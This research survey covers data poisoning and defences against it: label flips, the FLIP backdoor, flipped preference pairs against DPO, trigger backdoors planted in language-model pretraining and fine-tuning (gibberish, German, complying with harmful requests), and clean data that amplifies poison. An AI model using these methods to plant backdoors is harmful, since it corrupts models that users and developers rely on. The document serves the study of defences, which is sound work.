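| Squared loss | 91.8% | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| Squared loss with relaxation | 93.0% | 91.4% | 90.0% |
| GCE | 91.5% | 89.7% | 89.6% |

When the estimate was five points too high, the squared loss with relaxation lost at most about half a point. Combining the relaxation with MAE lowered accuracy in two of the three cases.

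The relaxation also helped under much heavier corruption on a simpler task, telling the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 apart. With 60% wrong labels, it raised accuracy from 77 to 96% for cross-entropy and from 74 to 97% for the squared loss. At 65%, it raised accuracy from 46 to 67% and from 45 to 87%. With three classes, 65% is close to the theoretical limit of two thirds, but the correct label is still the most common, making up 35% of each digit's labels against 32.5% for each wrong one. If an attacker gave all the mislabelled examples of a digit the same wrong label, that label would outnumber the correct one at any rate above 50%.

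### Wrong labels combined with adversarial perturbation

Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments combined wrong labels with adversarial training on all ten digits. During training, they altered every image by one large step in the direction that most increased its loss. They then tested the network on images with steps of various sizes. The table compares ordinary adversarial training with a version that also learned example weights:

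| Wrong labels | Step at test time | Adversarial training | With learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 97% | 96% |
| 0% | Full | 86% | 83% |
| 20% | None | 58% | 96% |
| 20% | Full | 88% | 83% |
| 30% | None | 26% | 86% |
| 30% | Full | 98% | 77% |

Learned weights prevented a collapse on unaltered images but gave lower accuracy on fully perturbed ones. With ordinary adversarial training, the network oddly did better on heavily altered images than on clean ones, and better with 30% wrong labels than with none. The altered images probably revealed their labels, because the attack computes each step from the label and a network can learn to recognise the step and ignore the digit. If so, the 98% does not show real robustness, and the experiment is better evidence about wrong labels than about adversarial examples.

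The weights moved largely as intended. Of the 48,000 training examples, 9,600 (20%) had wrong labels. After 49 updates, 97% of the mislabelled examples had lost at least three quarters of their weight, compared with 3% of the clean ones. Much of the freed weight had gone to 25 examples, all of them clean. The rule does not guarantee this, because it gives more weight to whichever examples the network fits best.

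*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) develops a related objective, partly to address label poisoning. This objective also minimises the loss over distributions close to the training data, and in effect identifies mislabelled examples during training and then forgets them.

### Labels that an attacker has chosen

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from random errors, whereas an attacker can choose wrong labels that work together.

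*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested defences against FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only the training labels. The attacker trains networks on a copy of the data that contains an ordinary backdoor, then searches for wrong labels that make a network trained on the original images develop in the same way. Changing 1,500 of the CIFAR-10 labels (3%) made a network classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

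Dey and Islam ranked the training images by loss and counted how many clean ones a defender would have to delete to catch 90% of the false labels. The count was 14,382 when the attack labelled trucks as deer, and 29,393, or about 61% of all the clean images, when it labelled dogs as cats. Dogs resemble cats, so a dog labelled as a cat does not stand out much. However, the losses came from a fully trained network, so the test does not show how well a method that uses early losses, such as ITLM, would have done.

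Confident Learning, a method for finding random label errors, did not have this handicap. It looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, and here the prediction for each image came from a classifier trained on other images. Dey and Islam let it delete the same number of images as a simpler check, which compares each image with the average image of every class. Both methods used features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never received the labels in question. After deleting the suspicious images, Dey and Islam retrained the network and measured how often the backdoor still worked:

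| Defence | Trucks as deer | Dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident Learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.2% | 25.7% |

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. On the dogs, Confident Learning was slightly better overall than the simpler check at ranking false labels above correct ones. But it placed fewer false labels at the top of the list, which is the part a defender deletes.

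The choice of features mattered more than the choice of test. Another test counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. In the dog attack, with DINOv2 features, it ranked a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 96.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was only 54.6% with features from the poisoned network, but 99.5% with features from the same kind of network trained on correct labels. The poisoned network's features work poorly because training fitted them to the false labels, which makes those labels look normal.

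An attacker who knows the defence can avoid it. When the attacker in the dog experiment chose only labels that would pass the comparison with class averages, that check detected 1.4% of them. The neighbour check detected 58.5%, but using it instead did not clearly improve the retrained model. However, limiting the choice of labels weakened the attack, which succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence.

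All of these tests involve mislabelled images. Even a perfect detector of wrong labels would find nothing to remove in a clean-label backdoor attack, whose poisoned images are correctly labelled. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends label checks for attacks that use wrong labels, and other tools, such as audits of a network's internal features, for clean-label backdoors.

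## Poisoned preference data and documents in language models

Developers also use labels to teach language models which answers people prefer. They collect preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person liked better. An attacker who reverses that record flips a label without writing any text.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these pairs to train a separate model that predicts people's choices, then trains the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative from 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs.

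### What a flipped pair does to DPO

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. For each pair it computes a margin

t = β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]

Here y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and reference models give a response, and β is a positive setting. The margin t is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−t)), and swapping the two responses changes t to −t.

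Most of the theory assumes a log-linear model, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its log-probability is a weighted sum of them plus a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt. The constants cancel in the margin, so the margin depends on the two responses only through v, the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the rejected one. DPO then becomes logistic regression on these differences.

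Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the model's implicit probability of the recorded preference. The gradient of the pair's loss is −β(1 − p)v. Flipping the preference changes the gradient to βpv, which adds βv for any p. For example, the gradient goes from −0.25βv to 0.75βv when p is 0.75, and from −0.75βv to 0.25βv when p is 0.25.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, used this property to design attacks. Since every flip contributes a fixed vector, the attacker only has to find a set of vectors that add up to the desired change in the gradient. A defender can also use the property, because flipping a pair changes the average gradient by at most the length of βv divided by the number of pairs. The defender can compute that length before training, without knowing whether the pair is already flipped, since a flip only reverses the direction of v.

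### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds two defences on this length, which serves as each pair's impact score. The defender supplies K, an upper limit on the number of flipped pairs, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the impact score of every pair.
2. Rank the pairs from the highest score to the lowest.
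3. Under Trim-K, drop the top K pairs. Under Soft-Trim-K, keep them, but multiply the loss of the pair at rank r by e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where τ is a setting.
4. Train with ordinary DPO on the retained or reweighted pairs.

With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the soft version gives the top-ranked pair a weight of 0.09, the pair at rank 24,000 a weight of 0.30, and the pair at rank 48,000 almost its full weight.

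Unlike the residuals that TRIM uses, the impact score does not depend on the current fit, so poisoned examples cannot lower their scores by pulling the model towards themselves. The defender also computes the score only once, so the procedure cannot get stuck with a bad subset. But like leverage, the score does not distinguish harmful examples from valuable ones.

### A bound that cannot favour trimming

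Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K flips can push Trim-K away from DPO on the full clean data. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score left after trimming. The two average gradients then differ by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term covers the bias from dropping pairs, which arises even when all the data are clean. The second covers flipped pairs that remain after trimming. If the parameters stay in a bounded region where the loss has enough curvature, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most this limit divided by the curvature, however long training lasts.

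Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N. The trimming bound is S/N plus two more terms, so it can never be lower. For example, with 1,000 pairs, 50 flips, an average of 0.15 for the top 50 scores and a cutoff δ of 0.10, the trimming bound is 0.0125 + 0.0053 = 0.0178, while the bound for undefended DPO is 0.0075.

Trimming may still be the better choice, because its actual bias can be far below the formula's bound. If the gradients of the dropped pairs point in much the same direction as the rest, losing those pairs changes the average gradient very little. In the example, surviving flips contribute at most 0.0053, so Trim-K has the better guarantee if its actual bias is below 0.0022, less than a fifth of the 0.0125 that the formula allows. The defender cannot check this exactly without the clean labels. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem "does not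 rank robust DPO methods".

### Earlier losses for random flips

Earlier robust versions of DPO dealt with careless annotators. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference flips independently with a known probability ε below one half. With ℓ for the logistic loss, they compare two corrections:

- Conservative DPO (cDPO), an existing method, uses (1 − ε)ℓ(t) + εℓ(−t), which discourages the model from becoming too sure of any recorded preference.
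- Their own robust DPO (rDPO) uses [(1 − ε)ℓ(t) − εℓ(−t)]/(1 − 2ε), which equals the clean loss on average over the random flips.

The guarantee for rDPO weakens by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, so when 30% of preferences are flipped, rDPO needs about six times as much data to guarantee the same accuracy. In a test on generating positive film reviews with 40% of the preferences flipped, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

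This correction does not make rDPO tolerant of outliers, because it increases the pull of every recorded pair, including flipped ones, by a constant. The constant is ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.75 at a flip rate of 30%, while the ordinary pull never exceeds 1 in the same units. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the net effect is in the right direction because clean pairs outnumber flipped ones, but that reasoning holds only for random flips.

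Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), reduces the influence of badly fitted pairs. It multiplies each pair's gradient by p^(1/b), up to a common factor, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled preference and b is a setting. With b = 1, the same model minimises both this loss and the mean absolute error, which tolerates noise.

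In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove that under DPO, cDPO and rDPO, a flipped pair's influence does not fall to zero as the model fits it worse and worse. They make the same claim about Dr. DPO, which is hard to reconcile with its weights, since p^(1/b) goes to zero with p, the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a flipped pair's influence by p^γ, with γ = 2 in most of their tests. At that setting, a recorded preference with a probability of 1% keeps only 0.01% of its usual influence.

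When 40% of the preference labels were randomly flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO beat the data set's preferred responses in 63% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 58% for ordinary DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues also estimate that about a quarter of the labels are noisy in HH, Anthropic's widely used set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. If an attacker flipped another 1%, those flips would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

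### Random, high-impact and targeted flips

Yang and colleagues compared these approaches on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a data set drawn from Reddit. They trained log-linear models on 160,000 pairs, with 384 features per response from a small frozen text model, and flipped 30% of the pairs in three ways:

- at random
- starting with the highest impact scores
- with a targeted attack, which greedily picks flips whose combined push makes a chosen bad model look like a minimum of the loss

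In the targeted attack, the bad model was as far from the reference model as the clean model was, but in the opposite direction.

The table shows how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate responses diverged from those of DPO on clean data, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zero means identical choices. The divergence does not assess the quality of the responses. Some methods also penalised the model for moving away from the reference model.

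| Method | Random flips | Highest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | **0.018** | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO | **0.010** | 0.304 | 1.079 |
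| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | **0.103** |

Trim-K does very well when the attacker flips the highest-scoring pairs, because it then removes every flipped pair. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and Trim-K has the same divergence when the data are clean and the defender wrongly expects 48,000 flips. Soft-Trim-K reduces this divergence to 0.007.

The targeted attack chooses flips by direction as well as size, and Trim-K drops only 42% of them. Trimming therefore lowers the poison rate only from 30% to about 25% while discarding nearly 28,000 clean pairs, and the result is worse than with no defence.

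The penalty provides most of the protection against this attack, reducing the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming reduces it further to 0.118. Choosing which pairs to drop by impact score helps a little, since dropping the same number at random, with the penalty still in place, left the divergence about 0.009 higher. However, the penalty itself causes a divergence of 0.069 on clean data.

The results for rDPO and Dr. DPO show that robustness to random preference flips may not extend to targeted ones. When given the true flip rate, rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack. Methods that drop or weight training pairs by their loss have a similar weakness. Once a model starts to fit coordinated flips, the clean pairs that contradict them have higher loss, so Dr. DPO reduces the weight of the clean pairs.

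WDPO takes the opposite approach and minimises a worst-case loss over small shifts in the data. Under the targeted attack, it beat every version of trimming, as did KLDPO, a related method that gives badly fitted pairs more weight and diverged from clean DPO by 0.107. On clean data, WDPO and KLDPO still diverged from clean DPO by 0.096 and 0.089, so they ended up about equally far from it with or without an attack.

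### Three data sets and a wrong guess

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three data sets: SHP, HH and UltraFeedback, which contains preferences generated by AI. This time they measured divergence on only two candidate responses per prompt, so the figures are not comparable with those above:

| Data set | Flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
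|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

Trim-K without the penalty did not beat undefended DPO on any of the three data sets at any flip rate tested (5, 10, 20 or 30%). With the penalty, it was much better than DPO at the higher rates but hardly better than the penalty alone. At 5%, the most realistic of these rates, every method with the penalty did more harm than the attack.

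In another test, the true flip rate was 20% and the defender's guess ranged from 0 to 32%. Without the penalty, larger guesses generally made the result worse, even as they approached the correct rate. Yang and colleagues also let the defender choose K by comparing each trained model with one trained on clean data, which a real defender would not have. In eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was to drop nothing.

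None of these experiments trained a language model. In a neural network, the vector that a flip adds to the gradient changes as the parameters change, so the score is no longer fixed and the proofs do not apply. Yang and colleagues ran a first test on tiny networks of 272 parameters, computing the scores once at the start. With 30% targeted flips, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106, but barely changed it for Trim-K without the penalty (0.294).

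### A fixed number of documents

Trim-K needs a limit on the number of poisoned examples, while many other defences need a limit on their share. The difference matters for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, which uses text mostly from the public web. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to poison a fixed share of it.

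Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The goal was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

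The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

The success of a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that adapts a pretrained model. Poisoned fine-tuning examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

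Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they studied only simple behaviours.

These results suggest that a tiny poison rate, and the strong guarantee it gives to defences whose bounds depend on that rate, is little evidence of safety from backdoors. Between the smallest and largest models, ε fell by a factor of about 22, so a bound proportional to √ε would fall to about a fifth of its value, yet the backdoor was just as effective. This is consistent with such bounds, because they limit the average loss on clean data, where the trigger almost never appears.

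A quota that trimmed 1% of the largest model's data would remove about 2.6 billion tokens to get rid of 420,000 poisoned ones, and it would work only if the poisoned text ranked within that 1%. The gibberish documents probably would, because random tokens are hard to predict, but fluent German text might not.

### Clean data that strengthens poison

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, extra clean data did little to weaken the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it made the poison much stronger.

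Clarke and colleagues told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained numbers and no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these examples alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists for users with other names or no name, which the model had written without the German instruction. When asked ordinary questions, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

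Longer training does not explain the difference, because training on the poison alone for as many steps still produced no German. Nor does the effect depend on hidden signals in number lists:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured with the trigger present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading script | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
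| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Calls a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third experiment used a small image classifier. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the clean images had to resemble the poisoned ones.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has one feature for the task and another for the trigger. In the poisoned data, both features are always present, so either could account for the unusual behaviour. A penalty on large weights favours the task feature, which is larger and therefore needs a smaller weight. Ordinary questions do not contain the task, so the behaviour never appears on them. When the data also include clean examples of the same task, the task feature can no longer account for the behaviour, and only the trigger feature can.

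In this model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger evokes is

1/(1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q between 0 and 1 measures how closely their tasks match, and a and c are constants that reflect the penalty. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 76%.

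The formula also requires a minimum amount of poison, however much clean data there is. In the German experiment, the minimum was about 500 examples alongside 100,000 clean ones. The formula does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from poison alone once it had 50,000 examples. The language-model experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

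The two sets of findings may be compatible. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, every data set contained equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, which were answered, and harmful requests without it, which were refused. These data sets therefore already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

The poison rate is an even less reliable guide when clean data can activate the poison. With 30,000 number lists in total, the share of German answers was 0% when none of the lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% when all were. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone would see nothing wrong, and could then create the backdoor by diluting the batch with similar clean data. Scoring each example in isolation can't reveal the danger either, because the same 5,000 lists are harmless in one training set and harmful in another.

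Removing the trigger, by deleting the names from all the prompts, did eliminate the German answers in all nine versions of the experiment that Clarke and colleagues tried. They suggest that developers who combine data from several sources could remove or standardise features that identify the source, such as templates and tags, but they have not tested this as a defence.

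## Poison that the model fits well, and the limits of any defence

Most outlier-tolerant defences assume that a model fits poison worse than it fits clean data. A capped loss, a trimming quota and a weight that shrinks as the loss grows all reduce the influence of examples with large errors. The assumption fails when the poison lies close to the clean data, when there is enough poison to pull the model towards it, or when a network learns the poison before the clean examples.

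A small data set shows the first of these failures. Suppose 90 clean records all have input 1, half with label 0 and half with label 2, so the best slope is 1. An attacker adds ten records with input 1 and label 2, a poison rate of 10%. Each added record is identical to 45 of the clean records.

Least squares now gives a slope of 1.10, and the Huber loss with threshold 1 gives 1.18. TRIM gives 1.22, more than double the damage under least squares, even if the defender sets it to drop exactly the number of poisoned records, ten. After the least-squares fit, the clean records with label 0 have residuals of size 1.10 and all the records with label 2 have residuals of size 0.90, so TRIM drops ten clean records. A perfect solver would do the same, because the 90 records that TRIM keeps have a total squared loss of 85.6, while the 90 clean ones have a loss of 90.

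### Stealthy poison in regression

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* tested this weakness on real data. Its attack has a setting α that balances damage against the risk of detection. At α = 1 the attacker considers only damage, which tends to put the poison far from the clean data. At lower values the poison moves closer to the clean data, so each poisoned example does less harm but is harder to find.

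An attacker can make up for the weaker effect by adding more poison, and the study tested poison rates up to 45%. Such rates would be implausible for a public data set with many contributors, but the researchers argue that they are realistic for sensor data, because a few suppliers make most of the devices and an attacker who can compromise one device can often compromise many others with little extra effort. Stealth matters more to a poisoner than to most attackers, since a defender who notices the poison can throw away the whole training set.

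The researchers used four data sets, on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 examples. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence. The researchers measured how much each defence reduced the error on new data compared with ordinary training, so a negative figure meant that the defence increased the error.

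Against the stealthiest attack, at α = 0.1, most defences did harm. Huber regression did poorly at every level of stealth on every data set except the appliances one. TRIM and SEVER usually helped when there was little poison and did worse as the amount grew. Even at α = 1, some defences reduced the error only at low poison rates, such as those below 15%. Results were worse overall for small neural networks than for linear regression.

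The researchers put TRIM and SEVER at a disadvantage by having them remove 40% of the data whatever the true poison rate. When 10% of the data was poisoned, even a perfect detector would have had to discard a third of the clean examples. This may explain some of the harm at low poison rates, but not the failures at high rates, where 40% was close to the right amount to remove.

A simpler experiment removed the handicap. The clean data followed a line with slope 0.8 plus random noise, and TRIM received the exact number of poisoned points. TRIM still began to miss some poisoned points once they made up about 24% of the data. The researchers think the poison had by then pulled the fitted line so far that clean points had errors as large as the poisoned ones. This is consistent with the theorem of Jagielski and colleagues, which at a poison rate of 24% allows an error up to 46% above the clean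 loss even for the best possible subset.

The problem extends beyond regression on tables of numbers to world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that poison close to a model's natural prediction error remained effective against a TRIM-style defence.

### BayesClean

The regression study also proposes a defence, BayesClean, which replaces the quota with an estimate of uncertainty. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every input x a predicted label μ and a variance

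σ² = (estimated noise in the labels) + xᵀΣx

where Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the model's parameters. BayesClean keeps the examples whose labels lie near the prediction, as measured in units of σ, and trains the final model on them.

The defender does not have to guess the poison rate, because BayesClean estimates the noise σ from the data. Poison that disagrees with the clean examples raises this estimate and widens the accepted range, so BayesClean rejects fewer clean examples than it would with a fixed range. TRIM's quota does not adjust in this way.

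BayesClean was about as good as the other defences at low poison rates and against attacks that ignored detection. It beat most of them once the poison rate passed 20 to 30%, including when the poison was stealthy. Its main rival was DUTI, an older method that uses a set of trusted examples about 3% the size of the training data. DUTI did well on three of the data sets but poorly on the Boston house prices.

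BayesClean has no guarantee, and the attacker in these tests did not know about it, so the results do not show how well it would handle poison designed to stay within its accepted range. It also discards a lot of clean data. The experiments kept only examples within half a standard deviation of the prediction, and if errors follow a normal distribution, just 38% of clean examples lie that close. (The published algorithm instead compares the size of the label with the size of μ + 0.5σ, so an example with label 0 always passes.) Because the underlying model is linear, BayesClean may also mistake a real curve in the data for noise or poison.

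### An earlier warning about filtering

Research on classifiers had reached a similar conclusion some years before. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways of removing suspicious examples before training. One removed the examples with the highest loss, much as TRIM does. The other four used an example's distance from its class centre, its position along the line between the two class centres, its distance from its nearest neighbours, or its fit to the main directions of variation in the data.

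These filters defeated every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but not new attacks that took the filters into account. With about 3% poison, the new attacks raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The attacker had considerable advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

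The filters failed because they evaluated each example separately, while the attacker coordinated the poisoned ones. A point far from all the clean data passes a nearest-neighbour filter if other poisoned points surround it. Clustered poison also has more combined influence on the model, so the model fits it more closely and its loss falls. The two copies of (10,0) in the earlier regression example worked in the same way.

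Koh and colleagues also warn that a stronger penalty on large weights can make a model more vulnerable. The penalty limits the effect of any single example, but it can also prevent the model from fitting the poison, which then continues to influence the parameters. In Yang and colleagues' preference data, however, a penalty provided most of the protection. That penalty kept the model close to a trusted reference model, whereas a penalty on an SVM's weights only keeps them small.

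### Backdoors that a network learns first

In neural networks, an example's loss changes during training. Shen and Sanghavi found in experiments that networks fitted clean examples before bad ones, so iterative trimming dropped the examples with the highest early loss. However, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that networks fitted backdoored examples before clean ones, and treated a low early loss as the warning sign.

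In one study, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, using nine different backdoor attacks in turn. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the backdoored images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. The network also tended to learn the more successful attacks faster. A trigger that always appears with the same label is an easy pattern, so the network learns it sooner than it learns to recognise a cat in many poses.

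If the model fits the poisoned examples well, a defender who trims the worst-fitted examples will keep all the poison. Removing the best-fitted examples is not enough either, according to Li and colleagues. Some backdoored images still have a high loss even when the average loss of backdoored images is low, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. If the defender trains for longer before removing examples, many clean images will have a low loss too.

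Anti-backdoor learning therefore has two stages:

1. Early in training, whenever the loss of an example falls below 0.5, reverse its gradient to push the loss back up. Clean examples then stay near 0.5, while backdoored ones tend to fall below it. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
2. For the rest of training, lower the loss on the remaining examples as usual, but raise it on the ones set aside.

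The second stage makes the network unlearn the link between the trigger and the label. It needs to find only some of the backdoored examples, because they all share this link. Li and colleagues report that setting aside 1% of the data was enough even when half the dataset was poisoned. Across ten attacks, the trained networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on clean data, and the backdoors succeeded about as often as random guessing.

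Li and colleagues suggest that earlier work found clean examples easier to learn because it tested only simple patch attacks. That cannot be the full explanation, because the original patch attack was one of the nine they tested, and the network learned it quickly too. The amount of poison probably matters. Shen and Sanghavi used 250 watermarked images, about 0.5% of the training set, while Li and colleagues used 5,000 and found that the loss on backdoored images falls faster as the poison rate rises.

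How early a network learns bad examples therefore seems to depend on how many there are and how much they have in common. It learns random wrong labels late because they share no pattern, and it learns thousands of images with the same trigger early. It may learn a small backdoor somewhere between the two, and then selecting the examples with the highest or lowest loss does not isolate the backdoor.

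Trimming the examples with high loss protects against one kind of poison but may concentrate the kind that the model fits well. Trimming the examples with low loss too would discard more clean data and still miss poison in the middle. Some attacks already slow the early fall in loss on poisoned examples. Later methods try to separate clean and poisoned data more accurately. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists one that updates the division during training and another that gradually removes clean examples from the suspicious group.

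### Rare but correct examples

Trimming either end of the loss ranking will discard some clean examples. Trimming the high end does the most harm to rare cases. Suppose that 1,000 patient records include 20 from people with an uncommon gene who need a different drug, and that a defender expects 5% of the records to be poisoned and so drops the 50 with the highest loss. A simple model fits the other 980 patients and gets these 20 wrong. All 20 are then likely to be dropped, which would leave the final model with no training data on such patients.

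The overall error rate, the usual measure of success, hides this harm. If the model recommends the wrong drug to everyone with the gene, its error rate is 100% in that group but only 2% overall. The standard theory allows such losses by design. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li observe that a learner may in effect ignore very unlikely examples because they contribute negligible error. That is true of the average error, but the patients with the gene would still get the wrong drug.

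A flexible model can learn the rare group's pattern if it trains for long enough, but a defence that selects examples by their early loss may remove the group before then. Generalised cross-entropy has a milder form of the same problem. Anti-backdoor learning is more likely to lose easy, typical examples, which should matter less because many similar ones remain.

Rare groups also take the fewest false records to poison. If an attacker adds 20 false records to the 1,000, those records make up only 2% of the training set but half of the records about people with the gene. A defence based on the overall poison rate would treat this as a minor attack.

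The defender could examine the dropped records and notice that 20 of them agree with one another. But a coordinated attack would also produce a few examples that agree with one another and contradict the rest. Telling genuine records from poison requires information from outside the data, such as a medical explanation or a trusted source.

### The Kearns and Li limit

This ambiguity limits every possible defence. Kearns and Li proved the limit for an attacker who controls each example with probability ε and can replace the examples they control with anything. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a simple version of the proof with only two inputs, u and v.

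Two candidate rules agree that u is positive. The first rule says that v is positive too, and the second says that it is negative. The learner knows that one of them is correct but not which. Let τ be the probability that a clean example has input v, so that the rules disagree on a share τ of the clean data. Whenever the attacker controls an example, it becomes v with the wrong label. The learner then sees three kinds of example:

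| Example | Share of the training set | With ε = 10% and τ = 11.1% |
|---|---|---|
| u, positive | (1 − ε)(1 − τ) | 80% |
| v with the correct label | (1 − ε)τ | 10% |
| v with the wrong label | ε | 10% |

The two labels of v are equally common when (1 − ε)τ = ε, which gives

τ = ε/(1 − ε)

At this value the training data look the same whichever rule is correct. Any method that chooses the right rule in one case must choose the wrong one in the other, with an error of τ. With a poison rate of 10%, an attacker can therefore hide a disagreement of 11.1%. More data or computing power does not help, because the shares in the table stay the same. If the disagreement is smaller than τ, the attacker can use part of the budget to make the two labels equally common and submit honest examples with the rest.

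The ratio ε/(1 − ε) is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. Setting it equal to τ and solving for ε gives τ/(1 + τ), the limit mentioned alongside the results of Long and Servedio.

With unlimited computation, a learner can reach this limit by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If a perfect rule exists, it makes mistakes only on the poison, which is a share ε of the training set. A rule with error e on clean data makes mistakes on at least (1 − ε)e of the training set. The learner can choose this rule only if (1 − ε)e is at most ε, so the chosen rule's error is at most ε/(1 − ε), apart from the effects of a finite sample. This method requires minimising the 0-1 loss, which is usually impractical.

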